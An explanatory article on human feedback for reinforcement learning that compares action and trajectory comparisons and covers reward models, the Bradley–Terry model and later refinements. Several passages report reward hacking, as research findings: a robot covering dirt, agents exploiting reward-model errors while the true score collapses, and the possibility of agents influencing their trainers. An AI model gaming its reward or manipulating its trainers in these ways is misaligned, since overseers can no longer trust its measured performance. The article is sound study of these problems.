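# Action comparisons and trajectory comparisons as human feedback for reinforcement learning agents

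## What is the trainer asked to judge, and what is learned from the answer?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a video game or a furnished room, receives a number called the reward after each step, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Usually an engineer writes the reward function, the formula that turns events into those numbers. This works when success is easy to measure. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples of tasks where success is hard to measure. Nobody has a good formula for telling from a robot's sensor readings whether an egg is properly scrambled. A rough formula can also backfire. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*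 (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) describes an imagined vacuum-cleaning robot that earns its reward once its camera sees no dirt, which it can achieve by covering the dirt up instead of cleaning the floor.

A person can often recognise good behaviour without being able to write it down or perform it. That person, the trainer, can therefore judge what the agent does, and the agent can learn from those judgements. The trainer could in principle give every reward personally, but agents may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, so usually the trainer gives a modest number of answers and a learning algorithm generalises from them. However, an agent may learn to influence its trainer or to exploit the trainer's mistakes, as Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The trainer's answers can also correct a hand-written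 reward function instead of replacing it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses comparisons between trajectories to repair an existing, flawed reward function in this way.

Trainers can answer quite different questions, such as which of two complete runs went better or which of two actions the agent should take now.

### The wet-floor example

A robot has to fetch an item from a desk. In the trainer's mind the item is worth +5, every step costs 1, and crossing a wet patch of floor costs a further 4. The robot does not know these numbers. It stands at a fork. The short route takes 4 steps and crosses the wet patch on step 3, for a total of 5 − 4 − 4 = −3. The dry route takes 6 steps and stays dry, for a total of 5 − 6 = −1. (Neither total is positive, but standing still also costs 1 per step, so the robot may as well go.)

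The standard terms of the field fit onto this errand as follows.

- A state $s$ is the situation the agent is in, here the robot's position and whether it has the item.
- An action $a$ is one of the moves open to the agent in that state.
- A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the agent's rule for choosing: it gives the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$.
- A trajectory $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, s_H)$ is the sequence of states and actions in one run. The number of steps, $H$, is its horizon.
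- A segment $\sigma = (s_i, a_i, \dots, s_j)$ is a short stretch of a trajectory. Christiano and colleagues' segments were one to two seconds of video.
- The reward $r(s,a)$ is the number for a single step: −1 on dry floor, −5 on the wet patch, +4 on the step that reaches the desk.
- The return $R(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r(s_t, a_t)$ is the sum of the rewards over a trajectory. Over a segment, the same sum goes by the name of partial return.
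- The value $V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R(\tau) \mid s_0 = s]$ is the return the agent can expect from state $s$ onwards if it follows policy $\pi$.
- The Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[r(s,a) + V^\pi(s')]$ is the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ first, lands in state $s'$, and follows $\pi$ from there.
- The advantage $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$ is how much better or worse action $a$ is than what the policy would get on average from that state.

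Many papers also discount later rewards, but this errand is short enough not to need that. An asterisk marks the optimal policy, so $V^*$ at the fork is −1, the return of the dry route. Turning towards the wet corridor has a $Q^*$ of −3, so its advantage $A^*$ is −2. The dry turn has an advantage of 0. Under the optimal policy, no advantage can be above zero, because no action is better than the best one. Regret is the total return lost through suboptimal actions in a stretch of behaviour, $-\sum_t A^*(s_t,a_t)$, which is 2 for the short, wet route and 0 for the dry one.

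Reward and advantage are easy to confuse, and a step-by-step account of the short route pulls them apart:

| Step on the short route | Reward $r$ | Value $V^*$ before the step | Advantage $A^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Turn towards the wet corridor | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| 2. Walk on | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| 3. Cross the wet patch | −5 | −1 | 0 |
| 4. Reach the desk | +4 | +4 | 0 |
| Total | −3 | | −2 |

The robot receives its worst reward at step 3, when it gets its wheels wet, but its only bad decision is the turn at step 1. By step 3, crossing the puddle is the best move left, because carrying on brings −1 from there, while going back to the fork and taking the dry route would bring −3. A trainer who objects to the puddle and a trainer who objects to the turn are therefore both right, but they are reporting different quantities, and the designer of the learning algorithm has to assume which one the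 feedback describes.

### Which run was better, and which way now?

The designer also needs some rule that connects answers to scores. Nearly everyone starts from the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each option $x$ has a hidden score $u(x)$ and that the chance of preferring $x$ to $y$ is a logistic function of the difference:

$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u(x) - u(y))}}$$

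When two options have equal scores, the model gives each a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A lead of 2 raises the higher-scoring option's chance to about 88 per cent, and a lead of 5 raises it to more than 99. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 to both scores changes nothing. Christiano and colleagues compared the model to the Elo ratings used in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. The model allows for a trainer who errs, particularly on close calls, but it cannot represent circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, show that a population can have circular preferences even when each member's preferences are consistent.

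In a trajectory comparison, the trainer watches the robot complete both routes and says which run was better. The scores are the returns, −1 and −3, so the probability that the trainer prefers the dry route is $1/(1+e^{-2}) \approx 0.88$. In an action comparison, the robot stops at the fork and the trainer says which way it should go. The scores are now the Q-values of the two turns, which are also −1 and −3, so the probability is again about 0.88. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) models both formats this way. The choice between trajectories depends on the difference in return, and the choice between actions depends on the difference in $Q^*$. Since both actions start from the same state, the difference in $Q^*$ is also the difference in advantage.

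The two kinds of comparison agree here partly because both runs start at the same fork and end at the desk, and nothing happens by chance. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) point out in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that judging by return and judging by regret are equivalent under those conditions. If the robot wasted three steps on the dry route, its return would fall to −4. A trainer comparing whole runs would then favour the wet one with probability 0.73, although the dry turn was still the right choice at the fork. The action comparison would not change, because $Q^*$ is calculated for optimal behaviour after the turn. Chance can also make the outcome a poor guide to the decision, as in Knox and colleagues' example of buying a lottery ticket, a poor decision that occasionally leads to an excellent outcome.

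A more practical difference is that a trainer comparing trajectories has seen the puddle, while a trainer comparing actions at the fork has to foresee it. Wirth and colleagues call action comparisons demanding because the trainer must know the long-term outcome of each action, and they call trajectory comparisons arguably the least demanding format. If the trainer looks only one step ahead, both turns have a reward of −1, so the trainer is equally likely to choose either. If the trainer counts the steps correctly but does not know that the floor is wet, the short route seems worth +1 and the dry one −1. The probability of choosing the dry route then drops to 0.12, so this trainer is as likely to choose the wrong route as an informed trainer is to choose the right one.

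Comparing clips requires foresight, as comparing actions does, when the clips end before the consequences arrive. If both of the robot's runs are cut after two steps, each has a partial return of −2, and the trainer can prefer the dry one only by thinking about what comes next. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of an agent looking for treasure on a grid, where two trainers with the same goal prefer different clips because they hold different beliefs about the grid. A trainer who believes that an agent leaving on the left reappears on the right will prefer the clip in which it heads left, while a trainer who believes that the left side is a dead end will prefer the other clip.

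Equally, a designer can lend the trainer some foresight without giving up action comparisons. Wirth and colleagues describe a 2012 method by Johannes Fürnkranz and co-workers in which the system tries each available action from the same state, plays out what follows under a given policy, and lets the trainer compare the actions by looking at those samples. Frye and Feige (2019), in *PARENTING*, begin with single actions and lengthen the clips as training proceeds, on the grounds that a trainer who misses a good move in isolation will favour it once its benefits are on the screen. (They tested this with a programmed stand-in for the trainer, which answered perfectly, so the experiments do not show that people do so.)

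### Four choices that often travel together

"Trajectory comparison" often refers to the method Christiano and colleagues used, which is still common. It combines four separate decisions: the trainer compares trajectories, sees them as short video clips, is shown pairs picked by a system, and gives answers that are used to train a reward model, a learned function that predicts the reward the trainer has in mind. Other researchers have made these decisions differently.

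Methods differ in the unit that the trainer judges, which can be an action, a segment or a whole trajectory. Kaufmann and colleagues note that larger units give the trainer more context but leave the problem of credit assignment (working out which steps made the run good or bad), while smaller units are easier to learn from but more tedious to judge. Formally, an action comparison is a trajectory comparison between two runs of one step each. Some methods infer action comparisons from trajectory comparisons. *RoDiF* (2026), a method for fine-tuning robot policies, collects one verdict per pair of trajectories because labelling every action takes too much work. It then assumes that each step of the winning run probably beats the matching step of the losing one. That assumption is too strong for the robot at the fork, because only the first of the short route's four steps was a mistake.

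The trainer can compare or score units of any size, from a single action to an entire run. A score can mark one action as good or bad, or one run as a success or a failure, without explicitly comparing it to an alternative. Kaufmann and colleagues observe that a score given on its own has no reference point, so the trainer must keep the scores consistent, whereas a comparison provides a reference point but requires two things worth comparing. Scores can still be used for preference-based learning, as *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) does with trainers' real-time scores.

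In agent-initiated feedback, the agent or a rule in the system decides when to ask. For example, Frye and Feige's agent is more likely to pause and offer two candidate actions when its surroundings are unfamiliar. In trainer-initiated feedback, the trainer decides when to comment or intervene. Who chooses the timing does not determine whether the feedback applies to single timesteps or whole trajectories. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026), the trainer interrupts a robot and takes over, and the method can treat that one intervention either as a single preference for the corrected trajectory over the planned one or as a series of preferences between matching timesteps of the two.

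The remaining decision is what to train with the answers. The table gives a few of the combinations in use. TAMER, in the second row, is a 2009 method that Zhang, Torabi and colleagues review in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019). The last two rows come from *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) and *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023).

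| Method | Unit | Answer | Who picks the moment | What the answers train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Segment | Comparison | System | Reward model |
| TAMER, in Zhang and colleagues | Action | Score | Trainer, while watching | Prediction of the trainer's score |
| Frye and Feige | Action, then longer clips | Comparison | Agent | Policy |
| *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* | Action | Comparison | System | Advantage function |
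| Hejna and colleagues | Segment | Comparison | Nobody: the answers already exist | Policy |

Comparisons of either segments or actions can train a policy without a reward model. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains the policy directly from either kind. To handle circular preferences, Munos and colleagues use a preference model that takes two options at once and predicts which one people would choose, without giving either a score of its own.

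What the answers train can even depend on interpretation alone. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, write the usual formula for segments with an unnamed function $g$ in it:

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \mathrm{logistic}\Big(\sum_t g(\sigma_{1,t}) - \sum_t g(\sigma_{2,t})\Big)$$

Here $\sigma_{1,t}$ is step $t$ of the first segment. An algorithm fits $g$ to the trainer's answers in the same way whatever $g$ stands for. If the trainer was adding up rewards, $g$ is a reward function, and the agent still has to work out which actions lead to high totals. If the trainer was judging by regret, $g$ is the optimal advantage function, and the agent only has to take the action with the highest $g$ in each state. For the robot at the fork, the reward is −1 in both directions, so it has to plan the whole route before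 it can choose between them. If it has learned the advantages, 0 and −2, it can pick the better direction without planning.

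## How do comparisons of trajectories become a reward model?

Christiano and colleagues assumed that trainers add up rewards, so they fitted a reward model, $\hat r(s,a)$, to the trainers' answers. This model is a neural network that takes one step of behaviour as input and outputs one number. Trainers don't supply these numbers, so the training procedure infers them from judgements of whole clips. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the policy on the network's output, as it would on a hand-written reward.

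### The loop of 2017

1. The policy acts in the environment, and the system cuts segments out of its trajectories. At the outset the policy is untrained and moves at random.
2. The system chooses which pairs of segments to show. It keeps an ensemble of three reward models, each fitted to a different random sample of the answers so far. It draws ten times as many pairs as it needs, has every model predict the trainer's answer, and keeps the pairs on which the predictions differ most.
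3. The trainer watches both clips and picks one, declares a tie, or answers "can't tell", in which case the system throws the pair away.
4. The system refits the reward models, so that the sums of their per-step rewards explain the answers collected so far.
5. The reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to maximise the average of the three models' rewards. The improved policy produces new trajectories, and the loop starts again.

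These processes run at the same time, and the questions become less frequent as training continues. Christiano and colleagues called choosing pairs by disagreement a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

The refitting in step 4 minimises a cross-entropy loss, a standard measure of how badly a set of predicted probabilities fits the answers that people gave:

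$$\mathrm{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{(\sigma^1,\sigma^2,\mu)} \Big[\mu(1)\ln \hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) + \mu(2)\ln \hat P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1)\Big]$$

Here $\hat P$ is the Bradley–Terry probability, where each segment's score is the sum of $\hat r$ over that segment. The pair $\mu$ is (1, 0) if the trainer chose the first segment, (0, 1) if the trainer chose the second, and (½, ½) for a tie.

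Suppose the trainer watches the robot fetch the item by both routes and prefers the dry one. If the dry run is $\sigma^1$, only the first term of the loss is nonzero, and the loss is $-\ln \hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2)$. A new reward model that gives every step a reward of 0 gives each answer a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. A model that has no penalty for the wet patch is wrong in the same way as a trainer who does not know that the floor is wet. It gives the trainer's actual answer a probability of only 0.12, for a loss of 2.13. With the true rewards, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. A tie is also informative, because its loss is lowest when the two total rewards are equal.

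Christiano and colleagues adjusted the formula to assume that the trainer answers at random 10 per cent of the time, because people make some mistakes even when one clip is clearly better. The predicted probability of an answer therefore never drops below 0.05, so one mistaken answer can add no more than about 3 to the loss. They also rescaled the rewards before training the policy on them, because comparisons of equally long clips don't determine the zero point of the reward scale.

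### Results on simulated robots and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues mostly used tasks with a known reward function, which they hid from the agent, so that they could measure success. They blacked out the score in the Atari games and withheld the signals that mark a lost life or the end of a game, because these could have revealed the goal. Before making comparisons, contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and, for Atari, played the game for five minutes. Each comparison took them 3 to 5 seconds on average. The last three behaviours in the table had no reward function, and the researchers gave the feedback themselves.

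| Task | Comparisons by people | Human time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 per task | From about 30 minutes | Close to training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Up to 5 hours | Substantial learning on most games, as good as the true reward or better on some |
| Backflips by a one-legged robot | 900 | Under an hour | Repeated flips, landing upright |
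| Half-Cheetah robot moving on one leg | 800 | Under an hour | Learned |
| Staying level with other cars in the racing game Enduro | About 1,300 | About an hour | Level for much of the time, though changes of background confused the agent |

The trainers saw less than 1 per cent of what the agents did. Five hours of their time would have cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing.

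Christiano and colleagues also ran a simulated trainer, a program that always prefers the clip with the higher true reward. On most of the robot tasks, people's answers were between half as efficient as the program's and equally efficient. People did better than the program with a robot called Ant, apparently because the instructions asked them to prefer a robot that was standing upright, which happened to be a useful hint. In Enduro, an agent exploring at random rarely overtakes another car, but the human trainers rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and their agent beat one trained on the true reward. On Q\*bert, the agent trained by people never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to follow. Each of these results with human trainers comes from a single run, so the differences between individual games could easily be luck.

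### How long should a clip be?

Longer clips helped significantly more per clip but significantly less per frame, though Christiano and colleagues did not quantify either effect. With very short clips, trainers spent a while working out what was going on. With longer ones, their time grew roughly in proportion to clip length. Shortening a clip below the point where that growth begins saves little time, while lengthening it beyond that point adds time in proportion for frames that each help less. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose the shortest length at which the growth was already linear, which was 1.5 seconds for the robots and 1.7 seconds for Atari.

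They also tried single frames in place of clips, on the robot tasks only. Performance differed greatly, and they would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results. Trainers would not have saved much time in exchange, because comparing short clips is nearly as fast as comparing individual states. The answers in this test came from the simulated trainer, which needs no context, so human confusion cannot explain the shortfall. A verdict on one step carries less information about the reward than a verdict on the 15 to 60 steps in a clip. With people the gap may well be wider, since they often found longer Atari clips easier to judge. (A comparison of single frames is not an action comparison. The two frames usually show different states, so neither is an alternative to the other.)

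Earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues used short clips instead, and collected about a hundred times as many comparisons in less than ten times the human time. Short clips cut off the consequences of actions, so the instructions told trainers to judge only what they could see happen and to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. This suits a model that adds up the rewards in each clip, provided people judge that way.

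### Starting from demonstrations

A comparison can only rank things the agent already does. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game that takes a lot of exploration, an agent that starts by moving at random gives the trainer almost nothing to choose between. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) therefore began with recordings of an expert player. They trained the policy to imitate the recordings, then ran the comparison loop as before, keeping the recordings in the agent's training data throughout. In some experiments they also labeled some comparisons without asking the trainer, by pairing each of the agent's early clips with a clip from the expert and recording the expert's as the winner.

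About 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat pure imitation in seven of nine Atari games. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, comparisons without demonstrations produced no progress. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance, even counting the time spent playing. The saving is considerable, because the full schedule of 6,800 comparisons takes about nine hours at 750 an hour. Demonstrations hurt performance in Enduro, where the expert played rather poorly.

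Most of these figures come from a simulated trainer. When Ibarz and colleagues used contractors instead, 5 to 10 per cent of the answers were wrong, which mattered little in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge. In Pong and Breakout, the contractors cared more about the agent hitting the ball than about it scoring, so the agent could sometimes get more of the learned reward by dropping the ball and making an easy hit after the restart.

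### One answer, many steps

Those contractors had no way to say what they liked about a clip. A comparison covers dozens of steps but doesn't show which ones mattered, so the reward model has to infer how much each step contributed to the preference. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a review, lists this as a general challenge for trajectory comparisons.

In the wet-floor example, the trainer's answer gives information only about the difference between the two totals. Suppose the reward model correctly makes this difference 2. It may have done so by subtracting 2 for the wet patch, subtracting 0.5 for each of the four steps of the short route, or adding 2 for passing a pot plant that happens to stand beside the dry route. In each case the predicted probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13, but the robots will behave differently. A robot penalized for every step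 in the short corridor will keep avoiding it after the floor has dried. A robot that receives 2 each time it passes the plant may keep walking back and forth in front of it.

The fitting procedure does not favour the right explanation either. The slope of the loss with respect to the predicted reward has the same size, $1-\hat P$, at every step, so each correction pushes the reward of every step in the preferred clip up and that of every step in the other clip down equally. Varied comparisons eventually separate the steps that matter from those that don't. Both runs end with the robot reaching the desk, so the pushes on that event cancel if the network treats the two arrivals as the same. If a wet patch appears in losing clips on several different routes, its reward is pushed down every time. With only a few answers, coincidental features like the plant still affect the learned reward.

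*Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) describes how a reward model trained on few comparisons usually gets each clip's total reward right but distributes it wrongly within the clip, and then misjudges new trajectories. Its method needs no extra feedback from the trainer. It trains a second network to predict what happens next, and gives extra credit to the steps those predictions depend on most, such as the moment in Montezuma's Revenge when the agent lines up to leap from a platform. This assumes that the trainer was paying attention to the same moments.

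A comparison also doesn't show how much better one clip is than the other. Ibarz and colleagues point out that a clip worth 10 loses to a clip worth 11 in exactly the same way as it loses to a clip worth 100, so the model can learn the difference only from a chain of comparisons involving clips of intermediate value.

### Asking the trainer for more than a verdict

The obvious remedy is to ask the trainer which steps mattered. In *Tell me why*, Karalus (2024) let the trainer tick the important steps in both clips after choosing between them. The trainer does not mark whether a step was good or bad. The algorithm measures how much small changes in the input change the reward model's output at each step, and adds a penalty to the loss when the model is sensitive to steps the trainer did not tick. A second penalty limits how many steps the model is sensitive to, because people usually explain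 a choice by pointing to a few moments.

Karalus tested this on three simulated robots with 700 comparisons and ten runs per condition. With error-free answers, the ticks improved average performance on all three, but the gain was statistically significant only on Hopper. Both methods ended up at the same level, so the ticks only made learning faster. The gains were significant in a fair number of the tests with simulated human errors. However, a program answered the comparisons instead of people, and it derived the ticks from a policy that had already learned the task, which is a better source than most trainers could be. Ticking steps also takes more mental effort than choosing a clip, and Karalus did not measure how much more.

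In *PREDILECT*, Holk, Marta and Leite (2024) had people explain their choice in their own words. The language model GPT-4 turned each explanation into statements about a short list of features, such as "distance to people: high, and the trainer approved". A search then highlighted the stretch of the preferred clip where that feature was highest or lowest, and the loss pushed the reward there up or down. This lets a trainer prefer a clip and still object to part of it. In one example, the trainer picks the better of two runs but complains that the robot went too close to a group of people. A reward model trained only on the comparison could learn to reward going close.

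In simulation, Holk and colleagues' agent learned faster from 200 comparisons with highlights than from 400 comparisons alone. They also ran a study in which two groups of 20 people judged a simulated robot navigating among pedestrians, with each group giving 400 answers in total. The robot trained with explanations levelled off at a reward of just above 0.8, and the one trained without them at about 0.6. This is one of the few gains here measured with real trainers, but it is a gain per comparison, and the explaining group also had to write, which they did for 61 per cent of their choices. GPT-4 picked out the right features about 86 per cent of the time and sometimes added a feature nobody had mentioned. The designer also has to list the features beforehand, so an objection to anything not on the list is lost.

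In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026), trainers don't have to search for a stretch of video. They attach reason labels to the clip they prefer, and the reward model has to predict the reasons as well as the rewards. Both clips share the same start, goal and obstacles, which removes some of the spurious correlations that a reward model could otherwise learn.

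Such matched pairs are not always possible. Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained an agent that follows spoken-style instructions in a virtual house, where a person can ask for anything and the conversation is unscripted. Two five-minute sessions have too little in common for a meaningful comparison. The raters therefore watched one session at a time and clicked whenever the agent made progress towards its goal or regressed. They made 5.1 million marks over about 365,000 sessions, or about 14 per session.

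These marks look like scores, but Abramson and colleagues treated them as comparisons between moments. If a rater marks progress somewhere between time $t$ and a later time $t'$, the rater prefers the situation at $t'$, and a mark for slipping back means the opposite. (The method skips pairs of moments with both kinds of mark between them.) A network learns a utility $U$, a score for everything that has happened up to a given moment, by fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these pairs. The reward for a step is then the change in utility:

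$$r_t = U(x_{\le t+1}) - U(x_{\le t})$$

where $x_{\le t}$ is everything the agent has seen and heard up to time $t$. When the agent is asked for yellow fruit, the reward rises as it picks up a yellow one and falls as it grabs a red one.

After training on this reward, the agent succeeded in 89 per cent of live sessions with people, which was 93 per cent of the human success rate in the same role. On a test of placing one object next to another, it succeeded about twice as often as an agent trained only by imitation. The experiment shows that marks work where pairs of clips are hard to obtain, given a very large number of marks. Imitation was the only baseline, so the experiment did not test whether marks are better than comparisons of clips.

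Raters also tend to mark consequences rather than causes, such as the puddle rather than the turn that led to it. That is fine for a reward model, since the reinforcement learning algorithm can trace the consequence back to the action that caused it. Abramson and colleagues saw a danger in necessary steps that look bad. If raters keep marking such a step as a setback, the agent may learn to avoid it even when it is the only way to the goal.

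### Fewer comparisons, and where the reward model still fails

A reward model is most reliable on behaviour like the clips it was fitted to, but as the policy trains, its behaviour moves away from those clips. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it repeated the same rally endlessly. Ibarz and colleagues took reward models from successful runs, froze them and trained new agents on them. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward rose while the true score collapsed, because the agents had learned to exploit errors in the reward model. Ibarz and colleagues saw no lasting exploitation when the trainer kept comparing clips during training, since the trainer could rank each new exploit lower as it appeared.

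That protection costs answers, and later researchers have tried to need fewer of them. PEBBLE, a 2021 method by Kimin Lee and co-workers on which many others build, has the agent explore before anyone answers a question, and recalculates the rewards of all its stored experience whenever the reward model changes. Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *STAR*, went after the overfitting itself, which they trace to the loss function. If the trainer preferred the dry run, the loss keeps falling as the predicted gap between the two runs grows, from 0.13 at a gap of 2 to 0.007 at a gap of 5, and it never reaches a minimum. With a hundred answers to fit, a network can become wildly overconfident about every one of them. (Assuming that 10 per cent of answers are random does not prevent this. It limits the damage from a wrong answer, but a bigger gap still lowers the loss on a right one.)

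The remedy of Bai and colleagues is to record each answer as slightly uncertain, with a weight of $1-\varepsilon$ on the chosen clip and $\varepsilon$ on the other. The loss then has its minimum at a finite gap:

$$\sum_t \hat r(\sigma^1_t) - \sum_t \hat r(\sigma^2_t) = \ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the gap is 2.2, and for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ it is 4.6. The best $\varepsilon$ was larger when there were fewer answers, but too large a value distorts the rewards. A second component keeps the policy close to actions the agent has already tried, because estimates of long-term value tend to be too high for untried actions.

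With 100 answers from a simulated trainer, the method reached 96 per cent of the best performance on a running task and succeeded 65 per cent of the time on a task in which a robot arm opens a window. Success on the window task fell to 50 per cent without the uncertain labels and to 10 per cent with neither of the method's two components. Bai and colleagues also taught four new movements with 50 human comparisons each. One was a backflip by a one-legged robot, which had taken 900 comparisons with the same kind of robot in 2017, but these were video demonstrations and not a measured test of one method against the other. Some tasks still needed many more answers, such as pushing an object into a hole, which took 4,000 from the simulated trainer. The agents also received exact readings of their own state instead of learning from camera images.

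*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* reduces the number of answers needed by learning only a correction to the hand-written reward, and it adds a rule for how to make that correction. Suppose the engineer included the item and the step cost but forgot the puddle. The hand-written reward then ranks the short route first, while the trainer prefers the dry one. Either raising the dry route's rewards or lowering the short route's would resolve the disagreement. The method favours lowering, on the grounds that an agent exploiting a flawed reward has usually found something that is rewarded too highly. Where the hand-written reward already matches the trainer's preferences, the method is designed to leave it unchanged. In simulations of traffic control, insulin dosing, pandemic policy and a small grid world, it did as well as or better than every method it was compared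 with, including the 2017 loop, given the same number of simulated answers.

In the same experiments, the rival methods' performance often fluctuated or declined as more answers came in, because a small change in the reward can change the policy a great deal. An engineer who did not know the true reward could not have told when to stop. The repaired reward was steadier. In the traffic and pandemic simulations, the policy could train on it for longer without harm, but in the insulin simulation, longer training eventually made the policy worse.

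More comparisons do not necessarily fix this. Holk and colleagues cite an earlier study by Jeremy Tien and co-workers in which reward models learned irrelevant features that happened to correlate with good behaviour, even when trained on thousands of comparisons. In that study, larger models could make the problem worse.

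## How does a choice between two actions train an agent?

Training an agent with a reward model requires a separate reinforcement learning algorithm to learn a policy from the model's rewards. Action comparisons don't require this step, because each answer indicates which of two actions to choose in a state. A learning algorithm can fit the policy directly to the answers, much as it would fit an image classifier to labelled photographs.

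### Ranking the actions

Preference-based approximate policy iteration, a 2012 method that Wirth and colleagues describe, learns a ranking of all the available actions in each state. For every pair of actions, a small classifier takes the state as input and predicts which of the two is better. With $k$ actions there are $k(k-1)/2$ classifiers, so three actions need 3 and seventeen need 136. Each prediction counts as a vote, and the agent takes the action with the most votes.

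The method's designers took their motivation from chess, where commentators mark a move as excellent or a blunder without putting a number on it. In the experiments, however, no person compared anything. A simulator produced the preferences in four steps:

1. It starts in a given state, takes one action and then follows the current policy. It repeats this many times, because chance may affect the outcome.
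2. It does the same for each of the other actions.
3. If a statistical test finds one action significantly better than another, the pair goes into the training data.
4. After working through a sample of states, the system refits the classifiers. The new ranking is the new policy, and the loop starts again.

An older version of this loop kept a state only if one action beat all the others. That wastes a lot of simulation, because when many actions are similar, one is seldom clearly best, although many may be clearly worse than others. Both versions were tested on two standard tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and driving a car out of a steep valley, with the controls divided into 3, 5, 9 or 17 actions. As the number of actions grew, the older version's best success rate fell, while the pairwise version's hardly changed.

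Comparing pairs also helped where a numerical reward is hard to justify. Earlier researchers had simulated chemotherapy with a reward of −60 for the death of a patient. The 2012 method compared simulated courses of treatment instead. A course that the patient survived beat one in which the patient died. If the patient survived both, one course won only if it did better on both toxicity and tumour size, and otherwise neither won. The system ran ten pairs of courses for each pair of doses and recorded a preference for a dose if its courses won significantly more often. On 200 new virtual patients, the learned policy had a lower death rate than random dosing or any of the four fixed doses.

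With the simulated runs, a trainer doesn't need to foresee the consequences of each action, but the runs require a simulator that can start from any state as often as necessary.

### Pausing to ask

Frye and Feige have the agent question the trainer instead. Their agent moves around a grid. Before each step, it measures the familiarity of its surroundings, $f$, as the number of questions it has already asked with the same four neighbouring cells around it. It then pauses to ask a question with probability $p^f$, where the designer sets $p$. In new surroundings $f$ is 0, so the agent always asks. If $p$ is 0.5, the chance of another question halves with each one asked and is 12.5 per cent after three. If $p$ is 0.99, the chance is still about 61 per cent after fifty.

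When the agent pauses, it draws two different actions from its policy, the trainer picks one, and the agent carries it out. The trainer can also answer "either", which the system records as a tie. If both actions are unacceptably dangerous, the trainer can answer "neither", and the agent draws again. Outside a grid world, the options would have to be actions that a person can understand, such as a turn at a junction rather than a pattern of motor movements. Frye and Feige suggest showing the trainer a video forecast of each option.

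In familiar surroundings the agent mostly acts without asking the trainer, but it records some of its behaviour as pairs of clips for the trainer to compare later. Both clips in a pair start from the same state, one with the action the policy currently favours and the other with a different action. At first each clip is a single step long, so the trainer is still comparing two actions.

All the answers go into one loss:

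$$\mathrm{loss}(\pi) = -\sum_{(s,a^1,a^2,\mu)} \left[\mu(1)\ln \frac{\pi(a^1 \mid s)}{\pi(a^1 \mid s)+\pi(a^2 \mid s)} + \mu(2)\ln \frac{\pi(a^2 \mid s)}{\pi(a^1 \mid s)+\pi(a^2 \mid s)}\right]$$

As before, $\mu$ records the trainer's answer. This is the same cross-entropy loss that Christiano and colleagues used for their reward model, except that the predicted answer comes from the policy's probabilities.

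One update for the robot at the fork shows how it works. Suppose the robot can turn towards the dry route, turn towards the wet one or go back. Its policy network gives each action a score, and converts the scores to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. All the scores start at 0. The robot offers the two turns, and the trainer picks the dry one. The fraction in the loss is 0.5, so the loss is 0.69. Its slope is −0.5 for the dry turn's score, +0.5 for the wet turn's score and 0 for going back. A step of size 1 against the slope gives:

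| Action | Score before | Probability before | Score after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry turn | 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| Wet turn | 0 | 0.33 | −0.5 | 0.19 |
| Go back | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.31 |

The fraction has risen to 0.73 and the loss has fallen to 0.31. If the trainer gives the same answer again, the next update takes the fraction to 0.82. The robot is already more likely to take the dry route, and it has not had to estimate a reward or plan a path. However, the answer contains no information about going back, so that option has lost very little probability. (In a real network the same weights serve every state, so the update would also change the robot's choices at similar forks.)

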